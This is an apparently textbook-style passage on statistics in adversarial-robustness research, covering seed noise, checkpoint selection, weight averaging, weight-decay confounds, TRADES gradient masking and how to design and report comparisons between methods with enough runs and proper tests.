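Gowal and colleagues routinely measured robust error throughout training with forty-step PGD on 1,024 held-out images and kept the best checkpoint. Because adversarial training is noisier than ordinary training, they also trained two networks for each setting and kept the one with the lower validation error. The second network protects against a failed run but does little to improve a typical result. With a standard deviation of 0.23 points across seeds and 0.7 points in the validation estimate, choosing the better of two networks lowers the expected test error by only about 0.04 points.

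In the ten plain PGD runs, clean error varied by 1.20 points between the selected checkpoints, five times as much as robust error. This may be because validation selected checkpoints from different stages of training, with similar robust error but different clean error. The paper does not test this explanation, and clean error had a deviation of only 0.25 points in the ten runs with pseudo-labelled images.

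The attack used for selection also matters, because selecting with a weak attack can mean choosing the checkpoint on which that attack works least well. Gowal and colleagues found that MART, a training method that gives extra weight to misclassified images, can weaken PGD and so make a network appear more robust than it is. One large MART network had a robust error of 28.92% under twenty-step PGD and 39.37% under their stronger attacks. Gowal and colleagues therefore recommend using strong attacks on the validation images too.

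### Averaging the weights

Instead of averaging the errors of several checkpoints, a group can average their weights and evaluate the resulting network. The simplest version, stochastic weight averaging, takes the plain mean of weights saved during the later part of training. Gowal and colleagues used an exponential moving average, updated after every training step:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta' + (1-\tau)\theta$$

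Here $\theta$ are the weights the optimiser trains and $\theta'$ are the averaged weights, which play no part in training. The decay rate $\tau$ sets how quickly old weights lose influence. For the final models, $\tau$ was 0.995 per 1,024 training images, which gives the average a memory of about 200,000 images, or four passes through CIFAR-10.

In the one-weight model from the section on moving weights, a weight that fluctuates with variance $V$ around the minimum of a parabola with curvature $h$ raises the loss by $\tfrac12hV$ on average. Averaging the losses of $k$ checkpoints measures this expected increase more precisely but doesn't reduce it. Averaging $k$ independent weights reduces the variance to $V/k$ and the expected excess loss to $\tfrac12hV/k$, so it lowers the loss itself as well as its fluctuations. If neighbouring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.68, as they might after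 a learning-rate cut, averaging the weights of ten checkpoints would reduce the excess loss to about 40% of its original value, compared with 10% for independent weights.

This argument applies when the checkpoints lie around the same minimum. Runs with different seeds may settle in different regions, so the argument would not justify averaging their weights, and weight averaging cannot replace repeated runs.

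In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, weight averaging lowered robust error by 1.41 points without extra data and by 0.73 points with pseudo-labelled images. These improvements are roughly six and three times the spread of about 0.25 points between their baseline runs. Part of each improvement may come from trying several values of $\tau$. The averaged network also stayed near its lowest error for about 25 epochs, so the exact choice of checkpoint mattered less. Without averaging, their most robust checkpoint came shortly after the second learning-rate cut, whereas Rice and colleagues usually found it after the first. A stopping epoch from one paper may therefore not suit another group's training.

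*Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) compares stochastic weight averaging with a learned alternative called Weighted Optimization Trajectories (WOT). WOT saves the weights every 400 updates and uses held-out images to learn how much of each change between saved weights to keep. One version learns a single coefficient for each change, and the other learns a separate coefficient for each block of layers. The table gives robust test errors on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The best checkpoint was selected using ten-step PGD on a validation set.

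| Network | Training | Best checkpoint (%) | Last checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Plain PGD | 51.98 | 57.52 |
| ResNet-18 | Weight averaging | 51.07 | 51.39 |
| ResNet-18 | WOT, single coefficient | 51.96 | 51.64 |
| ResNet-18 | WOT, by block | 51.10 | 51.04 |
| Wide ResNet | Plain PGD | 48.23 | 53.22 |
| Wide ResNet | Weight averaging | 46.62 | 47.75 |
| Wide ResNet | WOT, single coefficient | 47.16 | 47.12 |
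| Wide ResNet | WOT, by block | 47.77 | 46.11 |

Weight averaging reduced the late rise in error from 5.5 to 0.3 points on the ResNet-18 and from 5.0 to 1.1 points on the Wide ResNet. Averaging can cancel back-and-forth movements in the weights, but if all the recent weights have drifted in a harmful direction, their average has too.

On the Wide ResNet, weight averaging beats block-wise WOT by 1.15 points at the best checkpoint but loses by 1.64 at the last. The paper's main comparisons of the two methods use the last checkpoint. Under AutoAttack, the "best" checkpoint of block-wise WOT was 1.66 points worse than its last one, so ten-step PGD on the validation images had selected the wrong checkpoint. WOT is steady at the end of training because its learned coefficients became very small after epoch 150 on the ResNet-18 and after epoch 100 on the Wide ResNet. The weights had almost stopped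 moving by then, so WOT is to some extent a form of early stopping.

The paper also gives two values for the baseline. In its main comparison, plain PGD training of the ResNet-18 with early stopping has an error of 52.57%, while the best checkpoint in the table above has 51.98%. Weight averaging at the last checkpoint lowers the error by 1.18 points relative to the first value and 0.59 relative to the second.

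Weight averaging did not help everywhere. On SVHN, the last averaged network had a robust error of 59.76%, compared with 54.28% for early-stopped plain training, probably because averaging began after the first learning-rate cut. Rice and colleagues found that robust overfitting on SVHN starts before that cut, so the average may have contained only weights that had already overfitted. With TRADES, averaging raised the error from 46.92% to 48.57% on the Wide ResNet but lowered it from 51.10% to 50.93% on the ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 difference is smaller than the typical seed noise, and the paper reports the mean of three runs only for its own method.

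## Cases where noise or settings passed for a method's effect

### What one run per method can show

Suppose robust test error has a standard deviation of 0.3 points between seeds, and a group trains one network with an old method and one with a new method. The difference between the two errors then has a standard deviation of $0.3\sqrt2\approx0.42$ points. If the errors are normally distributed and the new method has no effect, the chance that it still appears at least 0.5 points better is

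$$P\left(Z\ge\frac{0.5}{0.42}\right)\approx 0.12$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. If the new method really lowers the error by 0.3 points, it still appears worse than the old one in about 24% of comparisons.

These chances depend heavily on the standard deviation. A useless method appears at least half a point better 6% of the time if the standard deviation is 0.23 points, as Gowal and colleagues measured over ten PGD runs. This rises to 24% if it is 0.51 points, the total for a single last checkpoint in the previous section's example.

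If groups publish only the comparisons that come out well, the published gains are also too large. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs, a method with a real gain of 0.3 points measures at least 0.5 points better in 32% of comparisons, and its measured gain in those comparisons averages 0.78 points. If one new method in five had a real gain of 0.3 points and the rest had none, about 60% of the measured improvements of at least 0.5 points would come from methods with no real gain.

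Trying several variants of a method and reporting the best one makes this worse. The table covers the case where every variant is useless and the group trains each one once, then compares the best with a single run of the old method.

| Variants tried | Average lead of the best variant (points) | Chance of a lead of at least 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.35 | 33% |
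| 10 | 0.46 | 45% |

Retraining the chosen variant with new seeds removes the advantage it gained from being picked as the best of several tries. Giving the old method the same number of tries removes this advantage on average. Choosing the variant on validation images removes only the luck specific to the test images and keeps any real advantage of that particular network.

### Early-stopped PGD training against TRADES

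TRADES trains a network to classify unaltered images correctly, with a separate loss term that penalises changes in its predictions under attack. Its published robust error on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had an error of 54.2% under a twenty-step attack, so TRADES seemed almost 11 points better.

The two networks came from very different stages of training. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that the released TRADES code cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76, close to when robust error is usually lowest in an adversarial run. Mądry and colleagues trained for 200 epochs without early stopping.

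Rice and colleagues evaluated PGD training and TRADES at the same stages. When they ran the TRADES code to the end of the longer schedule, robust error rose to 50.6%. With the architecture and attack from the TRADES paper, the best checkpoint of their PGD run had a robust error of 42.3%, 1.1 points below the published TRADES figure. That checkpoint also beat the best checkpoint of their own TRADES run by 1.8 points with either version of the attack code.

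| Checkpoints compared | PGD training (%) | TRADES (%) | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training at the end, TRADES as published | 51.4 | 43.4 | TRADES, by 8.0 points |
| Both at the end | 51.4 | 50.6 | TRADES, by 0.8 points |
| Both at the best checkpoint | 43.2 | 45.0 | PGD training, by 1.8 points |

The first row mixes two versions of the attack code, but their results differ by only about a point. Most of the apparent gain from TRADES therefore came from the choice of checkpoint. The 0.8-point lead at the end could be noise. If each last-epochs average has a standard deviation of 0.41 points between runs, as in the earlier example, the difference between two averages has a standard deviation of 0.58 points.

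The 1.8-point lead for PGD training is larger than seed noise usually produces. It does not show that PGD training is the better method, because the two runs probably also differed in weight decay.

### Weight decay and other training settings

According to Pang and colleagues, Rice and colleagues used a weight decay of $5\times10^{-4}$, whereas the TRADES code uses $2\times10^{-4}$. Rice and colleagues say they changed only the length and schedule of the TRADES run, so that run presumably kept the lower value. Pang and colleagues trained the same large Wide ResNet with each method at each value. The table gives robust test errors on CIFAR-10.

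| Weight decay | PGD training, ten-step PGD (%) | TRADES, ten-step PGD (%) | PGD training, AutoAttack (%) | TRADES, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 47.92 | 45.40 | 51.28 | 49.06 |
| $5\times10^{-4}$ | 43.40 | 42.59 | 47.81 | 46.17 |

With equal weight decay, TRADES has the lower error under both attacks. But PGD training at $5\times10^{-4}$ beats TRADES at $2\times10^{-4}$ by 2.0 points under the PGD attack, close to the 1.8 points that Rice and colleagues found. Unequal weight decay could therefore explain why PGD training had the lower error in their comparison. The evidence is limited because Pang and colleagues give only one figure per setting, and the smallest TRADES lead in the table, 0.8 points, is about twice the standard deviation of a difference between two runs.

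A third common value, $1\times10^{-4}$, had a larger effect. At this value, PGD training had a robust error of 50.55% under PGD, 7.15 points higher than at $5\times10^{-4}$, and the increase under AutoAttack was 5.8 points. A network twice as wide showed similar increases of 7.8 and 5.7 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Clean error on the first network stayed between 13.9% and 14.1% at all three values, so it did not reveal the change in robust error.

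Pang and colleagues suggest that stronger weight decay moves the decision boundary further from the images. They also found that networks with less weight decay learn faster at first but start to overfit sooner. Cutting the learning rate earlier might therefore have improved the results for lower values, but when they tried it, a weight decay of $5\times10^{-4}$ still gave the most robust network.

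They also listed the settings behind 21 published methods. Four used a weight decay of $1\times10^{-4}$, nine used $2\times10^{-4}$ and eight used $5\times10^{-4}$, so two methods picked at random would differ in weight decay two times out of three. The number of epochs ranged from 30 to 300 and the batch size from 32 to 256. Only two methods stopped training early.

Running more seeds does not correct for unequal settings. Suppose a group trains ten networks using a new method that has no benefit, with weight decay $5\times10^{-4}$, and compares them with ten PGD runs at $1\times10^{-4}$. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.3 points, the standard error of the difference between the means is 0.13 points. The new method would appear about 7 points better, a difference of more than 50 standard errors, all of it due to weight decay. Unequal settings can also hide a real gain, as they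 may have done for TRADES.

Some other settings had effects of several points:

- **Batch size.** On the large network, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 increased the robust error under PGD from 43.4% to 49.8%. Raising the learning rate in proportion brought it back to 44.5%.
- **Optimiser.** On a ResNet-18, replacing stochastic gradient descent with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, increased the error from 46.4% to 51.1%.

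Warm-up, by contrast, made almost no difference. Pang and colleagues trained six ResNet-18 networks in which either the learning rate or the perturbation limit rose gradually over the first 10 to 20 epochs. If warm-up has no effect, these six runs and the one without it are effectively seven repeats of the same experiment. Their errors under AutoAttack have a standard deviation of 0.15 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.10 to 0.34. This is an indirect estimate of seed noise, but it is similar to the spreads that other groups measured directly under PGD.

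This estimate helps in judging smaller effects. Label smoothing trains the network to put slightly less than full probability on the correct class. Pang and colleagues tried four smoothing strengths on each of two networks. All eight runs had a lower error under AutoAttack than the same network's unsmoothed run, by 0.55 points on average. With a standard deviation of 0.2 points across seeds, the standard error of that average is about 0.16, so the benefit is probably real.

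They also conclude that too much smoothing is harmful, partly because the ResNet-18's error rose by 0.41 points when the strength went from 0.3 to 0.4. Two equally good settings would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time. On the larger network, the errors at those two strengths differed by only 0.01 points.

One of the techniques tested looks much better under PGD than under AutoAttack. It shortens the attack during training by stopping soon after an image is misclassified. Clean error fell by 3 to 4 points. Robust error rose by less than one point under PGD but by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack, so a group that used only PGD would have underestimated the loss of robustness.

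### TRADES runs that fail only with some seeds

The attacks can disagree even more, and whether they do can depend on the seed. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with a constant learning rate of 0.1. With identical settings, some runs were normal and others were what they call unstable. The table gives the test errors of one network of each kind.

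| Attack | Regular run (%) | Unstable run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 44.1 |
| Ten-step PGD | 75.6 | 71.3 |
| Square Attack | 75.7 | 87.9 |
| AutoAttack | 79.7 | 89.6 |

The unstable network appears 4.3 points more robust under PGD but is almost 10 points less robust under AutoAttack. The cause is gradient masking, in which the loss around each image becomes so jagged that the gradient at one point is a poor guide to where the loss is high a few steps away. PGD therefore often misses alterations that would fool the network. Square Attack uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it. It also has less information than PGD, so it should not normally do much better. Li and colleagues therefore count a run as unstable if its accuracy is at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack.

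The TRADES loss gives the network a way to reach this state. For one image it is

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the predicted probabilities change under attack, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this term. Training can reduce the second term by making the predictions steadier. It can also reduce it by making the loss so jagged that the training attack no longer finds the harmful alterations.

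Li and colleagues found signs of the second outcome. In some epochs of an unstable run, accuracy on the attacked training images was higher than on the clean ones, so the attack was making images easier to classify. The gradient of the second term also spiked when the instability began, while the gradient of the first stayed fairly steady.

They repeated each setting ten times with different seeds. The table gives the number of unstable runs.

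| Weight $\beta$ | Batch 128, learning rate 0.01 | Batch 128, learning rate 0.05 | Batch 128, learning rate 0.1 | Batch 256, learning rate 0.1 | Batch 512, learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The settings largely determine how likely a run is to fail. Chance matters most in the setting with seven failures, where the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 35% to 93%. A group that trained only one network there could easily see it fail or succeed.

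More seeds would not reveal the problem if the group used only PGD, because they would only make a misleading average more precise. At $\beta=3$ and a batch size of 256, regular runs had a mean error of 75.6% under PGD and 79.9% under AutoAttack, while unstable runs had 72.4% and 87.1%. Three regular and seven unstable runs would together average 73.3% under PGD, which looks like an improvement of more than two points over regular training. The same ten runs would average 84.9% under AutoAttack, which is 5 points worse than regular training.

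Selecting by PGD would make the error larger. If 70% of runs are unstable, a group that trains two networks has a 91% chance of getting at least one unstable network, and would usually keep an unstable one because its PGD error is lower. Selecting a checkpoint within a run has the same bias. Li and colleagues saw some runs become unstable and later recover without intervention, and choosing the checkpoint with the lowest PGD error would favour the unstable epochs.

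The failure also occurred with the usual learning-rate cuts at epochs 100 and 150. All three runs at $\beta=1$ were unstable, with mean errors of 71.2% under PGD and 95.2% under AutoAttack. None of the three runs at $\beta=3$ was unstable, and their mean errors were 71.5% under PGD and 77.1% under AutoAttack. The mean errors of the two settings therefore differed by 0.3 points under PGD and 18 points under AutoAttack.

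On CIFAR-10 with a constant learning rate, only one of 18 runs failed, at $\beta=1$. The problem is therefore probably much rarer in the most common test setting than on CIFAR-100.

A check on PGD itself can detect the failure more cheaply than AutoAttack. If $g$ is the gradient at the altered image $x^k$ where the attack ends, and $x^0$ is the original image, the check computes

$$\epsilon\|g\|_1-\langle x^k-x^0,\,g\rangle$$

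This measure is zero if the attack has moved every colour value as far as the limit allows in the direction of the final gradient, and large if that gradient points elsewhere. In one unstable run, the measure jumped at epoch 102, while accuracy under PGD barely changed.

When the jump occurred, Li and colleagues added random noise to the training images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. With the same seeds as the unstable runs, this lowered the mean AutoAttack error from 87.1% to 80.0%, almost the same as in regular runs. The repaired runs had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points across seeds, much smaller than the 7.1-point improvement.

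### A ranking that reversed with new seeds

A recent example involves language models and a measure other than robust test error. A developer may train a model to refuse harmful requests, but someone else can undo this by training it further on harmful examples. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared defences meant to make such training less effective. It used the harmful score, which is the percentage of answers to 699 malicious prompts that a separate classifier flags as harmful, so lower is better.

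Nguyen and colleagues first used one seed to test their method, BECON, and a rival called RepNoise. They then used three seeds in two of the attack settings where RepNoise had done better.

| Attack setting | Method | First seed (%) | Second seed (%) | Third seed (%) | Mean ± standard deviation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 ± 14.84 |
| 20 epochs | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 ± 1.66 |
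| Learning rate $5\times10^{-5}$ | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 ± 20.06 |
| Learning rate $5\times10^{-5}$ | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 ± 0.79 |

RepNoise was ahead by 11.7 and 24.7 points with the first seed but behind by at least 9 points with each of the other two, so its original lead was due to chance. At 20 epochs the means differ by 6.8 points, but the standard error of that difference is 8.6 points. At the learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, the means are less than a point apart. The new results therefore do not establish that BECON is better on average in these settings.

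The evidence that RepNoise varies more is stronger. If both methods' scores were normally distributed with equal spreads, a ratio of standard deviations as extreme as the one at 20 epochs would occur in about 2.5% of experiments with three runs per method. That figure probably overstates the evidence, because these settings were chosen because of an unusually good first run.

The choice of settings to rerun also favours BECON. Nguyen and colleagues describe the two they reran as those where RepNoise had done better, but RepNoise also led in their first results after 50 epochs and at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-4}$, by smaller margins. They did not rerun the settings where BECON had won. A method is more likely to have been unlucky in the settings where it lost, so rerunning only those tends to improve its record even if the method has not changed.

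### Gains larger than the seed spread

Other recent gains are too large for seed noise to explain. Nguyen and colleagues also tested one component of BECON alone on a different language model, with three seeds and three fine-tuning tasks. The component lowered the harmful score by 10.9 to 26.6 points compared with standard fine-tuning, and the standard deviation between seeds was at most 1.5 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the estimate is unlikely to be wrong by enough to overturn this result.

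In CIFAR-10 tests by Zhong and colleagues, a version of TRADES that trains against a one-step sparse attack had a robust error of 69.0%, while the two one-step variants of their own method averaged 37.0% and 37.9%. The TRADES figure has no reported spread, and one-step training can fail abruptly, but ordinary seed noise could not produce a difference of 31 points.

A gain can also be far larger than seed noise and still depend on the baseline. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani, 2022) adjusts weight decay at every update to keep its pull on the weights in fixed proportion to the gradient of the classification loss. The paper compares this method with the best fixed weight decay found in a search, which tried up to twice as many values for the fixed version as for the adaptive one. On CIFAR-10, the robust error under AutoAttack fell from 54.81%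 to 49.97%. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points across seeds, the 4.8-point gain is more than 11 times the standard deviation of a difference between two runs. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the gain was 0.5 points, too small to establish with one run of each method.

The CIFAR-10 baseline is weak, however. Pang and colleagues used ordinary PGD training with fixed weight decay and reached an AutoAttack error of 47.81%, 2.2 points lower than Ghiasi and colleagues reached with adaptive weight decay. Pang and colleagues used a deeper network, more attack steps during training and abrupt learning-rate cuts, whereas Ghiasi and colleagues lowered the rate smoothly. Rice and colleagues had found that the best checkpoint was worse with smooth schedules. Adaptive weight decay may still help with the stronger settings, but measuring that gain would require using them to train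 models with both fixed and adaptive weight decay.

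## How to design and report a comparison

In the example at the start, a network trained with an old method had a robust test error of 47.0%, and one trained with a new method had 46.5%. The group could claim that the second network is more robust than the first, or that the new method tends to produce more robust networks. The first claim is enough for someone choosing which of the two networks to download. The second claim is about runs that nobody has done yet, so the group would need to train more networks to support it.

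*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction. Its framework for comparing training procedures excludes networks that are already trained, because the test data are their only remaining source of variation.

### Comparing two finished networks

McNemar's test compares two classifiers on the same test images. It needs the result for each image, not just the two totals. Suppose the two networks gave these results on 10,000 images under the same attack:

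| | New network correct | New network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old network correct | 4,825 | 475 | 5,300 |
| Old network wrong | 525 | 4,175 | 4,700 |
| Total | 5,350 | 4,650 | 10,000 |

Images that both networks got right, or both got wrong, do not affect the difference between them. That leaves 1,000 images on which they disagree. If the networks were equally robust on photographs of this kind, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and the difference between the two counts would have a variance of about 1,000. The test therefore computes

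$$z=\frac{525-475}{\sqrt{525+475}}\approx 1.58$$

Two equally robust networks would differ by at least this much about 11% of the time, so the evidence for the new network is weak. If the two networks being compared had disagreed on only 600 images, split 325 to 275, their errors would still be 47.0% and 46.5%, but $z$ would be 2.04 and the probability 4%. A reader given only the totals cannot tell these cases apart. A test that treated the two errors as coming from separate sets of images would give $z=0.71$ in both cases.

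The test is valid only if the group chose its checkpoints using images that are not used in the test. A significant result does not show that the training methods differ, because two networks trained with the same method but different seeds can also have a real difference between them.

Jordan argues that a single run per configuration is enough if all runs have nearly the same error on new images, as he found for long runs of ordinary training. One network could then represent its method, so McNemar's test on one network from each method would support a claim about the methods as well as about the two networks. Whether adversarial training meets this condition is still unknown.

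### How many runs each method needs

Suppose each run gives one robust test error, with standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs, and the group trains $n$ networks per method. The difference between the two means then has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. To detect a true difference $\Delta$ in 80% of studies, with a 5% false-positive rate, $\Delta$ must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 times that standard deviation. Solving for $n$ gives

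$$n\approx\frac{2\times2.80^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

| Deviation between runs (points) | Runs per method for Δ = 0.3 | Runs per method for Δ = 0.5 | Runs per method for Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 16 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 44 | 16 | 4 |
| 4.3 | about 3,200 | about 1,160 | about 290 |

The last row uses the deviation between the final checkpoints of Rice and colleagues' run with pseudo-labelled images. It applies when a group reports one late checkpoint from runs that fluctuate that much. The deviation across Gowal and colleagues' ten runs with pseudo-labelled images was only 0.25 points, so steadier training and a better checkpoint rule can save far more computation than any statistical refinement.

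The formula assumes normally distributed errors and a known $\sigma$. With few runs, the group has to estimate $\sigma$ from the same results and use a t-test, which requires a larger difference to reach significance. For $\sigma=0.3$ and $\Delta=0.5$, a t-test with six runs per method would detect the difference only about 74% of the time, and seven runs are needed to reach 80%. The smallest entries in the table need one or two extra runs. One run per method is never enough, because it gives no estimate of $\sigma$.

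A permutation test doesn't assume that the results are normally distributed. It compares the observed difference with those from every possible reassignment of the results to the two methods. Three runs per method allow only 20 reassignments, so even if all three networks from one method beat all three from the other, the two-sided p-value would be 0.1. With four runs per method, the smallest possible value is 0.03.

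The planned number of runs is only as reliable as the estimate of $\sigma$. With five independent, normally distributed values, the 95% confidence interval for $\sigma$ extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. If five pilot runs give an estimate of 0.3 points, $\sigma$ could be between 0.18 and 0.86 points, and detecting a difference of 0.5 points could take between 2 and 47 runs per method. Ten pilot runs narrow the interval to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate.

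### Which random choices to vary

Bouthillier and colleagues measured the sources of variation in ordinary training on five tasks, including CIFAR-10. They changed each source 200 times while holding the others fixed. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the training examples.

They also repeated the search for good training settings 20 times with each of three search methods. On average, the luck of the search mattered about as much as the initial weights. This is a problem for the usual procedure, in which a group tunes a method once and then trains it with several seeds. All the runs share the luck of that one search, so their results are correlated. If one result has variance $V$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the average of $k$ results has variance

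$$\frac{V}{k}\big[1+(k-1)\rho\big]$$

With $\rho=0.1$, no number of runs can give a more precise estimate than ten independent runs. In the experiments, runs that varied only the initial weights were never more precise than about two runs with separate searches. Runs that varied everything except the search were as precise as 2 to 100 runs with separate searches, depending on the task. Doing 100 runs took 21 hours with one shared search and 1,070 hours with separate searches, about 51 times as long.

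In adversarial training, a new seed can change the initial weights, the image order, the crops and flips, and the starting points of the attack without extra training. Bouthillier and colleagues also recommend drawing a new split of training and test images for each run. This needs no extra training either, but the results would no longer be comparable with published errors on the standard CIFAR-10 test set.

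They also recommend pairing runs by using the same seeds and data splits for both methods, so that some of the variation cancels. Their appendix overstates the gain, because it gives the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as $\sigma_A+\sigma_B$. For independent runs, the correct value is $\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$, which is about 30% smaller when the two standard deviations are equal. Shared seeds may also cancel little of the variation in long training runs. In Jordan's experiments, a tiny change to one initial weight had almost the same effect as a new seed, and switching training methods changes far more than one weight. If paired results were uncorrelated, a paired t-test on seven pairs would give a confidence interval about 12% wider than an unpaired test.

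To decide whether method A beats method B, Bouthillier and colleagues estimate how often a run of A gives a better result than a run of B. They suggest 75% as the threshold for a meaningful improvement. If test error is normally distributed across runs with $\sigma=0.3$ points for each method, this threshold corresponds to a difference in mean error of 0.29 points. Detecting that difference with 5% false positives and 5% misses takes 29 runs per method. In Bouthillier and colleagues' simulations, the 75% criterion missed about 30% of meaningful improvements. Comparing single runs against a fixed threshold of roughly $2\sigma$ missed about 75% and produced about 10% false positives.

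Their rule counts a result as meaningful if the confidence interval for how often A wins has its lower end above 50% and its upper end above 75%. A result can therefore pass without showing that A wins three-quarters of the time, as long as the data leave that possible.

Jordan cites two studies in which the initial weights affected disagreement between networks more than the data order did, whereas Bouthillier and colleagues found that the two had about the same effect on test performance. Varying all sources of randomness between runs avoids having to settle which matters more. Banerjee and colleagues argue that test accuracy hides differences between networks, so they compare the full distribution of output scores. They measure what share of a network's outputs would have to be discarded before its distribution matched the average of many runs, and use this to suggest how many runs to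 train. Their method covers ordinary two-class problems. It could show differences between runs that have the same error, but a claim about robust test error would still have to be based on the errors.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a group wants to know whether its new method is better and considers 0.5 points the smallest improvement worth finding. Gowal and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.23 points across ten PGD runs, with a 95% interval of about 0.16 to 0.42. The group assumes a standard deviation of 0.3 points and trains seven networks per method. It excludes the original pair of networks because their good result prompted the study.

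A group comparing two training methods writes down its choices before training. Both methods get the same number of tuning trials, and the trials cover the same weight decay values. Each run keeps the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on 1,000 held-out training images, and AutoAttack then evaluates that checkpoint on the test set. The group also fixes the number of seeds, because adding runs until the difference becomes significant would push the false-positive rate well above 5%.

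The robust test errors come out as follows:

| Method | Seven seeds (%) | Mean (%) | Deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 47.0, 47.4, 46.7, 47.1, 46.8, 47.3, 46.7 | 47.0 | 0.28 |
| New | 46.6, 46.4, 46.8, 46.5, 47.0, 46.2, 46.7 | 46.6 | 0.26 |

The means differ by 0.4 points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.28^2+0.26^2}{7}}\approx0.15$$

A t-test gives a p-value of about 0.02 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.72 points for the difference in mean robust test error. Among all 49 pairings of an old network with a new one, the new one has the lower error in 86%, counting ties as half.

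This interval shows how the result might vary with new seeds on the same 10,000 test images, which may happen to favor the new method. To account for the choice of images, the group calculates, for each image, the share of old networks that failed on it minus the share of new networks that failed. If these 10,000 differences have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of their mean is $0.25/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.0025$, or 0.25 percentage points, and the 95% interval widens to −0.09 to 0.89 points. This interval accounts for the choice of images and the independent errors of each network, but not for real differences in quality between seeds, so it may still be too narrow.

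The group could report the result like this:

> Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the new method lowered mean robust test error on the standard CIFAR-10 test set from 47.0% to 46.6% (seven seeds per method). The 95% interval for the reduction is 0.08 to 0.72 points when it accounts only for variation between seeds, but it includes zero when it also accounts for the choice of test images.

### What to report

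A reader can check such a claim if the paper includes:

- the checkpoint rule, and whether the group fixed it before seeing the test results;
- the result of every seed, including failed runs, since an average of normal and collapsed runs describes neither;
- the full curve of robust test error for each run, which helps separate noise from drift;
- what each "±" covers (epochs, seeds or attack repeats), how many values went into it, and whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error;
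- the settings tried for each method and the number of trials;
- the attack, the perturbation limit, and a strict evaluation of every seed, because gradient masking can make a failed run look good under PGD;
- the error of each network on each test image, for paired tests;
- the hardware and software versions.

The last item matters because a seed does not fully determine a run. Bouthillier and colleagues got different results from different graphics processors and software versions. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) reports considerable variation in a Go-playing program even with a fixed seed.

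The choice of checkpoint can change the size of a gain even when the ranking stays the same. Cho and colleagues report results at both the best and last checkpoints for a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack, their method beats REAT, which gives rare classes more weight, by 1.9 points at the best checkpoint and 7.1 at the last. The choice of attack can also change the gap between methods. At the best checkpoint, REAT and another method, RoBal, are 0.65 points apart under PGD but 3.6 under AutoAttack.

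Neither comparison includes the spread between seeds, and neither does the main table of Zhong and colleagues, also from 2025. These two papers are a convenience sample, so they can't be used to estimate how many papers from 2025 and 2026 state their seeds or checkpoint rules. Both include repeated runs elsewhere, so they probably report more than is typical. In the related field of certified robustness, Le and Cao found no confidence intervals in the 11 papers they surveyed.

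### When repeated runs cost too much

Fourteen adversarial training runs take about as much computation as 140 ordinary ones, and strict evaluation adds more. According to Croce and colleagues, AutoAttack took 11.8 hours on one GPU for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, so evaluating fourteen of these networks would take about 165 hours. One evaluation per network is enough, since repeating it with four attack seeds changed the result by no more than a few hundredths of a percentage point.

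Reusing another group's baseline networks can reduce the number of networks that researchers need to train. If ten baseline networks have been released, five runs of the new method give a slightly more precise comparison than six new runs of each method. The new runs need to use the same training settings as the baseline, and the researchers should attack the released networks with the same code they use on their own, because changing the PGD code alone shifted errors by 0.9 points in Rice and colleagues' tests.

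Using smaller networks makes it possible to run more seeds, but the results are established only for networks of that size. Weight averaging with TRADES, for example, helped a ResNet-18 slightly but harmed a Wide ResNet. A reasonable compromise is to run the full comparison on the small network, then train two or three large ones per method to check whether the difference has the same sign and a similar magnitude.

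Using extra checkpoints or averaging weights can make each run's result more stable, but neither can replace extra seeds. A group that averages weights must do so for both methods, or the benefit of averaging will look like an advantage of the method that used it.

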